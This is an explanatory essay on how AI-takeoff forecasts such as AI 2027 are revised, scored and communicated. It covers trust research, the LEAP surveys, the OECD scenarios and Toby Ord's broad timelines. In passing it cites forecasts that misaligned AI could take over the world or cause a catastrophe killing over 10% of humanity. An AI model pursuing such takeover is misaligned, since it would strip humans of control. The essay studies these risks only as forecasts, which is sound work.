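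They advise campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. This may well get more people to act, but not necessarily on takeoff. A parent who demands age limits for chatbots has no particular reason to care whether an AI company automates its own research. The strategy works for takeoff only if public anger about everyday harms leads to laws about catastrophic risk, and the message test could not show that it does.

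Making a danger feel personal doesn't guarantee support for acting on it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this with two topics unrelated to AI risk. People used an AI system to help write stories about their own lives after cuts to medical training (the science funding topic) or a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading a ready-made story, this made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it increased support for action more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding.

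*AI 2027* may lead to action most directly through a small number of committed readers. Lifland told AXRP, without giving figures, that many people were entering AI safety because of the scenario, and that they probably had a clearer picture of the danger than people who entered for other reasons. A survey of people starting work in the field could show how many had read it, what they think it predicted, and whether they were already planning to change careers.

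## How revised forecasts affect trust

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times since *AI 2027* came out, moving them later until January 2026 and earlier since then. Forecasters have to revise their dates as they take in new evidence, but people who know the forecast by the year in its title may see a revision as a retreat or an admission of failure.

### Why a good forecast keeps moving

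A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month should raise it now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that full coding automation will arrive in 2027, and she is waiting for a report on how much AI speeds up research. She sees a 25% chance that the report will show a large speedup, which would raise her estimate to 60%, and a 75% chance that it will show a small one, which would lower her estimate to 20%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. Her estimate will change either way, and neither change would mean that 30% was a mistake.

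Her dates will also move if time passes without the milestone. In the earlier example with a hundred beads, 5 were in 2026 and 45 in the next four years, so the median was at the end of 2030. If the milestone isn't reached in 2026, 95 beads remain, and their median is in 2031. But the share of beads in 2027 rises from 14% to nearly 15%. "Expert delays AI forecast" and "Expert thinks AI more likely in 2027" would both be accurate headlines, although she has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in 2026.

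A published story keeps its original date, so readers tend to compare each new forecast with the year in the title instead of with the previous forecast. *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' median forecasts from the start. Someone who learned of those medians later could have thought the authors had backed down, even if they had never changed their minds.

### From 2070 to 2027

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI changed, using old posts, surveys and remarks.

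| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figures are rough. The 2070 date is a guess based on Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 estimate of a 50% chance by 2030 was for a different event, "the point of no return".

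The delays that made headlines in January were small compared with the earlier changes. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, and by January 2026 it had moved later by almost four years. Lifland's moved earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then later by about four years.

Lifland had better reasons for some revisions than for others. In 2022 he moved his median ten years earlier because AI had done much better than he predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved it again, at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. The gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three in April 2025, but if they were influencing each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

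Lifland's five recorded changes to his forecast between 2021 and April 2025 all moved it earlier. This pattern suggests that he was reacting too slowly, because after two or three changes he could have guessed the direction of the next. But AI may simply have surprised him five times. In July 2025 he moved his forecast later, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

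### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts of 2026 are for three different milestones, and comparing one milestone with another gives the wrong idea of what changed.

| Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | late 2029 (January), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) | early 2032 (January), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | around the end of 2028 (August), 2027 (November) | about 2030 (before the November update), 2027 (November) |
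| TED-AI | December 2030 (January), about mid-2029 (April) | January 2035 (January), about mid-2033 (April) |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They cited METR's faster trend and the commercial success of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were only slightly shorter and estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, compared with roughly 65% in April's update.

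The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down substantially. Their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. An author who gives 35% still thinks TED-AI will probably arrive in 2028 or later.

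Kokotajlo's new median for SAR was in 2027, at least a year earlier than before. His August median for the AC, an easier milestone, was November 2027, so a reader who compared that date with the new one would think he had hardly changed his mind.

The update's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests that the group had returned to a firm prediction of 2027, which is the misreading it had complained about in January.

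### The evidence behind the November change

The most important new evidence behind the revised forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to *Mother Jones*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

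Anthropic's internal index showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues also used.

In their August forecasts, such a speed-up was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of them, gave it less than a 4% chance by November. A result this surprising is a reason to doubt both the old model and the measurement.

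How much a reader should revise a forecast after a new report depends on how reliable the report's measurement is. Suppose she gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and a report would detect a real one 80% of the time but would also find one in 10% of cases where there was none. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 32 correct findings and 96 false ones, so a report that finds a speed-up should raise her estimate from 4% to 25%. If false findings occurred in only 2% of cases without a speed-up, she should raise it to about 62%.

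Outsiders can't easily judge how reliable METR's measurement is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but the public still has to take a great deal on trust. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

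Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarised other limits that METR openly acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress before the acceleration may also have been unusually slow. But automating more research could make progress faster than the index suggests. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence.

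Newer models that Anthropic hasn't released raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, but the public can't test them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

The AI Futures Project took the futures its old model had simulated and kept only those with a speed-up matching METR's estimate. In these, the median date for SAR was February 2027. But if fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had such a speed-up, the result depends on a small set of unusual runs from a model that had just made a bad prediction.

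The group also tried several simpler methods, mostly extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is not very reassuring, because most of them used Anthropic's figures on its own progress, automation or productivity. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are too optimistic, several methods will be wrong together. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly, might have made modelling errors, and had not reached strong conclusions about why the old model had failed.

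Eight days later, OpenAI published figures that pointed to a much smaller acceleration. A Russian technology site reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is about 17%, compared with 90% at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers also attributed most of the key ideas behind its latest models to people, which suggests that AI still lacked much of the research taste that SAR requires.

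The two companies' results could both be right. OpenAI compared its own version of an index with somebody else's, so its 17% is only a rough figure. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and a company can improve much faster in this way without the whole industry speeding up. OpenAI's report is therefore a good reason to be less confident in the November forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

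### How readers took the changes

The blogger W. F. Twyman wrote in *The Good News* that *AI 2027* had filled him with "existential dread". Some months later he noticed that the group behind it was "backpedaling" on its forecast, and decided that he should perhaps be less anxious. When *AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026, he calculated "a grand total change of thirteen years" and looked forward to a long and prosperous future.

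*AI 2040* is a recommendation, and by July the group's actual forecasts had been moving earlier for months. Twyman understood that the good outcome required leaders to make wise choices, but still read 2040 as the new predicted date. The label "recommendation" may therefore not be enough to keep readers from taking the date as a forecast when the title has the same form as the title of the earlier prediction.

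Twyman asked whether the urgency of *AI 2027* had been an accidental "bait and switch" and decided that it hadn't. He still trusted the authors' motives but no longer believed the danger was close. He is only one reader, and nobody appears to have measured how common his reaction was.

After the November update, Mowshowitz warned of the opposite mistake, that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario when it was only a possibility. He thought shorter timelines were justified, but put the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when 2027 turns out to be uneventful.

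He also thought many of those who changed their minds should have done so sooner. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A forecaster who revises can therefore lose credibility with one reader for having been too alarmed and with another for having been too slow to revise.

Writing the day after the update, Alex Wennerberg (2026) complained in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that dry qualifiers obscured the threat, both in the update and in comments on it by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris had given about a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year. Wennerberg assumed that such researchers were sincere, but thought their calm made their sincerity hard for other people to believe. He expected anyone with these beliefs to be frantic.

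The complaint is a little unfair to the update, which has 2027 in its subtitle and the SAR forecast in bold. The complaint is fairer about the consequences, because the update says that using a misaligned SAR to improve AI would put humanity in "an extremely bad position", which could describe almost any bad outcome.

Removing some qualifiers, such as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", would change the forecast, but the tone doesn't have to be dry. Kokotajlo wrote separately that he was "scared, sad, and angry", which showed readers how seriously he took the forecast without changing its numbers.

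### What uncertainty and false alarms do to trust

Forecasters may leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They gave people figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source, mostly when it was expressed in words instead of numbers.

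This is a reason for an AI forecaster to write "an 80% range from 2027 to 2050" instead of "there is a lot of uncertainty". But the experiments used estimates of existing facts, and participants never found out whether a figure had been wrong, so the results can't show how much trust people keep in a forecast after the predicted year passes without the event.

In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12–29% more deaths. This is what we would expect if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, though other differences between areas could explain part of it.

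Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in an experiment published in 2015. People received temperature forecasts and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecasts included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

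Revising a forecast may do less harm than forecasters fear. In 2020, Burgeno and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to close schools based on an original snow forecast and a revised one. Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust, though less when people also saw a probability. To the researchers' surprise, trust increased when the revised forecast differed from the original. They suggested that the change may have alerted people to the uncertainty.

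None of these studies involved AI, and AI forecasts differ in important ways. People know that snow forecasts improve as the day approaches, and they see the result almost immediately. Readers of AI forecasts may wait years, and in the meantime experts revise their dates in opposite directions. Readers may also count every failed prediction about AI as another false alarm, no matter who made it.

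Even so, the experiments suggest that forecasters should attach a probability to a named year before it passes. Readers who saw a 35–65% chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 have little reason to feel misled if it doesn't, but those who knew only the title *AI 2027* have more. If forecasters wait until January 2028 to explain modes and medians, the explanation will probably sound like an excuse.

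Some false alarms are also a sign that a warning system is working. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that damage is above 10%. A town that acts when the chance is exactly 10% will find the precaution unnecessary nine times out of ten. A warning about AI can likewise be justified even if the event probably won't happen that year, but only if the forecasters say in advance that it probably won't.

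### Scoring a forecast after one outcome

A single outcome can be evidence for one forecast over another, even though it can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are generally reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI Futures Project gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, Mowshowitz gives it 45%, and a confident sceptic gives it 2%.

| Forecast of SAR in 2027 | Probability given to what happens if it arrives | Probability given to what happens if it doesn't |
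|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Mowshowitz, 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Sceptic, 2% | 2% | 98% |

If SAR doesn't arrive, the result favours Mowshowitz over the project by 55 to 40, or about 1.4 to 1, so a reader who had trusted them equally should trust him slightly more. The same result favours the sceptic over the project by about 2.5 to 1, which is substantial but not overwhelming. If SAR does arrive, the result favours the project over the sceptic by 30 to 1. The sceptic could therefore lose much more trust in 2027 than they could gain.

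Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 60% and says 60%, she can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If she rounds up to 100% for a headline, she can expect 0.4.

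A forecast of when a milestone will arrive gives a probability that it will have arrived by each possible date. In August, Kokotajlo gave the AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's median was January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of April 2030, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome a 10% chance and Lifland a little under 50%. This would favour Lifland's forecast by almost five to one, even though nobody would yet know the arrival date.

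These comparisons apply only if the forecast's condition holds. If companies or governments substantially slow AI down, the November forecast for SAR should count as neither a success nor a failure. This could easily happen, since Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down that September. The forecasters should therefore say beforehand what counts as a substantial slowdown. Otherwise, they could blame almost any miss on a slowdown.

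Fair scoring also has to include the forecasts a group has replaced. If SAR arrives in 2027, the AI Futures Project can claim credit for its November forecast, but its August forecasts should count against it. If it doesn't, critics shouldn't score the November forecast alone and ignore the later dates the group gave in January. One solution is to score the forecast in force on each day and average the results, so that a forecaster gets little credit for a correct change made at the last moment.

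## Ways to combine probabilities with stories

People remember stories better than statistics, but they can't tell from a story alone how likely it is. Forecasters, companies and governments have tried several formats that combine stories with probabilities.

| Format | What the reader sees | What survives of the distribution | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scenarios | A few described futures with a probability for each | How much probability falls in each group of futures | The answers depend on how the writers divide up the futures | Large expert surveys, but apparently no tests on readers |
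| Unweighted scenarios | Described futures without probabilities | The span of futures the writers find plausible | Readers have to guess the odds | Long use in business and government, few experiments |
| Broad range | Two or more dates and the chance of falling between them | The spread, but not the shape | Can sound evasive | Experiments on trust in numerical ranges |
| Interactive model | A forecast that changes with its inputs | Potentially all of it | Takes time, and readers may mistake the default for the forecast | Little direct evidence |
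| Dotplot | Dots that each stand for an equally likely date | The shape, slightly rounded | No events or causes | Better decisions about catching a bus |
| Role-play | One chain of decisions made by players | One possible path per game | Many people's time | Better predictions of how conflicts ended |
| Scenario scrutiny | A story in which a policy works | Nothing, unless the writer adds odds | Writers may invent convenient events | Apparently none |

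### Scenarios with probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record). In 2025 it gave them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions covered what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone used it that way.

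*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) reproduces the slow description in full. In it, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help, and human-run labs still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid description, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human programmer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate description lies between the two.

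The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute at first reported these figures as the chances of each kind of progress, but it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030.

titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses, her best answer is the average share she should expect, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If LEAP scored the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares, even though she would still give rapid progress a 23% chance.

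The institute corrected its wording. The new version, which the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted, says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors rapid progress. This is accurate, but few readers will understand it at first glance. Some of the experts may not have understood the question either, since one respondent admitted misreading it. Ezra Karger, who worked on the report, defended asking experts to predict what panelists will say because researchers can score the answers in 2030, and said the report's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking people directly how likely each kind of progress is.

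Bouchard objected instead that even the slow description includes a lot of progress and that no option includes less. People who expected AI to stagnate also had to choose "slow", and the list may have led others to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow description, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the level it describes.

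Both sides have a point, because each description combines abilities that could arrive years apart. Leading models passed the eight-hour mark on METR's self-contained programming tasks in early 2026, but those tasks don't measure physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. A future with superhuman AI programmers and clumsy robots would fit none of the descriptions well.

The number of options also affects the probabilities people give. In experiments published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among listed outcomes lean towards equal shares. Splitting one outcome into two therefore tends to raise its total. If LEAP had offered both "no progress" and "slow progress", the two together might well have received more than 28%. The institute could check this by giving different lists to different respondents.

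An average also hides disagreement. A panel's average is 23% if everyone answers 23%, but also if a quarter answer 80% and the rest answer 4%. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributed about half of the variation across all its questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A published average should therefore come with the spread of individual answers.

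### What later waves added

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels.

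Comparisons such as "AI is like electricity" are vivid without having a plot, so they don't make a future seem more likely by adding detail. But they are vague about speed. Electricity took decades to change most people's lives, so a reader could easily assume that AI would take as long.

Weights also show how opinions change. Among experts who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But panels can be slow to react. The experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result within the range of their forecasts.

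The ninth wave used the slow and rapid descriptions as conditions. It asked how likely AI would be to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress by 2030 is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
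| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The story tells readers which future the number refers to, and the number tells them how dangerous the forecasters think that future is. A forecaster who also gives each story a probability can calculate an overall risk. Suppose she gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 28%, 49% and 23%, and puts the risks by 2100 at 2%, 4% and 10%. Her overall risk is 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 5%. (The 4% is invented.)

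The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or a fiercer race between companies.

The tenth wave, in summer 2026, shifted to benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* described what rapid progress might bring, including over a million fewer deaths from diseases nobody can yet eradicate and ten more years of life expectancy. Asking about both harms and benefits makes it harder to assume that "rapid progress" means disaster.

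### Scenarios without probabilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries, took the opposite approach. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios and deliberately gave them no probabilities:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does many tasks that take people hours, but makes things up and needs a lot of help |
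| Progress slows | Does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month, within limits that people set |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and revises its own plans as circumstances change |

Hobbs and colleagues considered the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and too uncertain to support accurate odds. Other groups have published similar sets. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose them partly for their diversity, which is sensible for testing policies but means that the set is not a representative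 sample of possible futures.

The Centre for Future Generations named Shell's energy scenarios as one of its models. Shell began writing scenarios around 1970, and Pierre Wack's team had its managers think through a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios because he thought people would be tempted to take only the most likely one seriously. He also warned against presenting three scenarios, because people tend to adopt the middle one as the forecast.

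Schwartz's advice against assigning probabilities to scenarios makes sense if the aim is to get people to think. A manager who hears that an oil crisis has a 20% chance may stop preparing for it, even if it would ruin the company. But an official deciding whether a precaution is worth taking needs at least a rough probability, and has to guess one if experts won't provide it.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this objection in *Nature* in 2001, after the IPCC had published emissions scenarios without probabilities. He feared that users would treat them all as equally likely, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest he was right to worry. A reader who treated the OECD's four scenarios this way would give a stall and acceleration a 25% chance each. If the OECD then split "progress continues" into two scenarios, the same reader would lower the chance of a stall to 20% without having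 learned anything new about AI.

Readers may also assume that the most dramatic scenario is the most likely. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that scientists and journalists were treating a very high-emissions scenario as "business as usual", when it was an increasingly implausible worst case. Nobody appears to have tested how likely readers of AI scenarios think each one is.

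The OECD paper contains some evidence about which scenarios are more likely. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, although the experts considered a wide range possible. This finding appears near the end of the paper but not in its executive summary, so a busy minister would probably miss it. The summary could have said that the middle two scenarios seemed more likely without implying false precision.

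Without probabilities, it is also hard to see when a set of scenarios is out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. METR's time horizon has since risen from about 3 hours to at least 16 hours, so progress evidently didn't stall that autumn. It could still stall later, but at a higher level of AI capability than they described. A forecaster who had given the stall scenario a 15% probability could now lower it, but the OECD didn't assign one.

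Forecasters can also assign probabilities to narrower questions instead of to the scenarios themselves. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on AI risk) wrote four scenarios for 2030, then asked workshop teams to forecast related policy questions. About 20 people took part, but an average of only five or six answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

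### Toby Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should spread their probability widely across possible AI timelines instead of arguing about whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people still disagree after years of debate, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many experts also have wide distributions.

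Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he put the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast was for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% range was 3 to 100 years away. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord kept the median but said he couldn't rule out arrival within the next nine months.

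Ord thinks a single number would misrepresent Kokotajlo's forecast. Most people who hear "four years" will think of something like three to five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the first year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. Ord imagines a smart policymaker summing up the forecast as "you have no idea when it will happen". He admits that this summary understates how much information the forecast contains, but prefers it to "four years".

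He also divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. This is a good way to present it because officials also plan by presidential term. It also shows why nobody should plan only for the most likely term, since the other terms together have a 65% chance.

Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever date they like from a wide range. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because it may well not erupt. Ord also warns against waiting for certainty, because the uncertainty will probably last until it is too late to do much. He wants governments to prepare for AI arriving soon, and people who already work on AI risk to take late arrival more seriously. By 2035, for example, the leading companies and the balance of power could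 be different, and unemployment could be in double digits.

In one of his examples, which is about writing a book, he estimates that the book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. With Kokotajlo's forecast, it would keep less than half. Both forecasts are broad, so knowing that a forecast is broad isn't enough to decide what to do.

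One commenter accepted the case for wide distributions but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter argued that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage and would still be fairly useful if AI takes longer. Ord agrees that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. Their disagreement is mostly about how much good a person can do in each future, which a distribution of dates doesn't measure.

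### Putting a range into plain words

Another commenter on Ord's essay liked distributions but couldn't use them with friends, who found "it could well be between 2030 and 2040" vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it likely by 2040. That wording is easy to understand, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 40%. Readers would learn more from "about a one-in-four chance before 2030", if that is the forecaster's estimate.

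Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, because American universities publish the middle half of their students' test scores in much the same way. The first commenter replied that three numbers would just confuse over 90% of people. Neither had evidence, but the question would be easy to test.

Participants then discussed whether *AI 2027* should have used a later year. Eli Lifland defended 2027, and one participant compared the choice to planning a project. A person might expect a job to take six months even though the steps she writes out add up to only four, because she allows for delays she can't predict individually. The four-month version is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. The first commenter objected that this made 2027 the date if everything went smoothly, not the date to expect.

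The objection is right about what the public needs. A colleague knows that step-by-step plans leave out delays, but most readers of a scenario don't. The project planner could avoid the problem by giving both numbers, and a scenario writer could do the same by stating the median next to the year in the title.

### Models and dots that readers can explore

The AI Futures Project lets visitors to its website change the inputs to its model and see how the forecast dates change. Readers can learn from this which assumptions matter, which they can't learn from a range or a story. METR found that changing one input could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and this finding is much more striking to readers who have just changed that input themselves.

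Many visitors will never change the inputs, so they will see only the default forecast. The January press errors came partly from the default setting. Visitors can also adjust the inputs until the model produces the date they already believed in, then take the result as support for their belief.

A better page might first ask visitors for their own forecast. In a 2017 study, Yea-Seul Kim and colleagues found that people remembered and understood data better if they first predicted it and then saw or explained how their prediction differed from it. That study used existing data, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether an interactive takeoff model improves understanding.

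A simpler addition would be the current forecast. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader claimed that Kokotajlo had told everyone only a year or two was left. Kokotajlo objected that the group had always published distributions. The reader answered that many people now associated the group with 2027, and suggested a front-page tracker showing how its forecast was changing.

Such a tracker could use a quantile dotplot, a chart in which each dot represents an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%, so a reader can estimate the chance of arrival before 2030 by counting the dots to the left of 2030. Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced these charts in 2016 for predictions of when a bus would arrive. People's probability estimates varied somewhat less with dots than with a smooth curve.

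In 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested whether the charts also improved decisions. People chose when to leave for a bus and earned more for better choices. Those who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw a single predicted time. Charts of the cumulative probability did nearly as well. Written probabilities did worse, and the results depended on which probability the text gave.

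This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a distribution if they can see it. But few readers know what they would do differently if AI arrived in 2029 instead of 2034, whereas people understand the consequences of missing a bus. Dots also don't show why AI might arrive early or late, so readers are likely to forget them as they do other statistics.

### Role-play

In a role-playing exercise, such as the war games behind *AI 2027*, nobody writes the story in advance, and players experience its uncertainty directly because they don't know what the others will do. Readers of a report on the game miss much of that uncertainty because they see only the path the players took.

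There is some evidence that role-play can improve forecasts. Kesten Green (2002) had people predict the outcomes of six real conflicts from disguised descriptions. Role-playing groups got 64% right, game theory experts 37%, and people using only their own judgement less than a third. These conflicts had few parties and few possible outcomes, but an AI takeoff has far more of both. The organisers of a game also have to decide how fast AI improves, so they can't use role-play to predict when takeoff will happen.

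A group that ran the same game many times could roughly estimate the chance of each outcome by counting how often it occurred. If 5 of 25 games ended in a treaty, the underlying chance of a treaty could be between about 10% and 40%, and that range would apply only to those players under those rules.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project has challenged people who have ideas for AI policy to put them through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a plausible, detailed story in which the policy works. Suppose the policy is that companies must pause when AI can automate AI research. The writer has to decide who notices that AI has reached this point, who orders the pause and why a rival country goes along with it. If the writer can't answer believably, the policy has a gap. The *AI 2027* team found one when it tried and failed to write a realistic ending with a longer pause.

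One test is whether each actor in the story has a reason to behave as the policy requires. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post thought this assumed too much rationality, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. One of the post's authors replied that the test is still a useful check. It counts against a policy if a major actor must defy its own incentives, but supporters can argue that the actor will be irrational in the required way. Another commenter wanted stories to specify who has the authority to order, verify and enforce a pause, because a plan can fail if nobody has that power.

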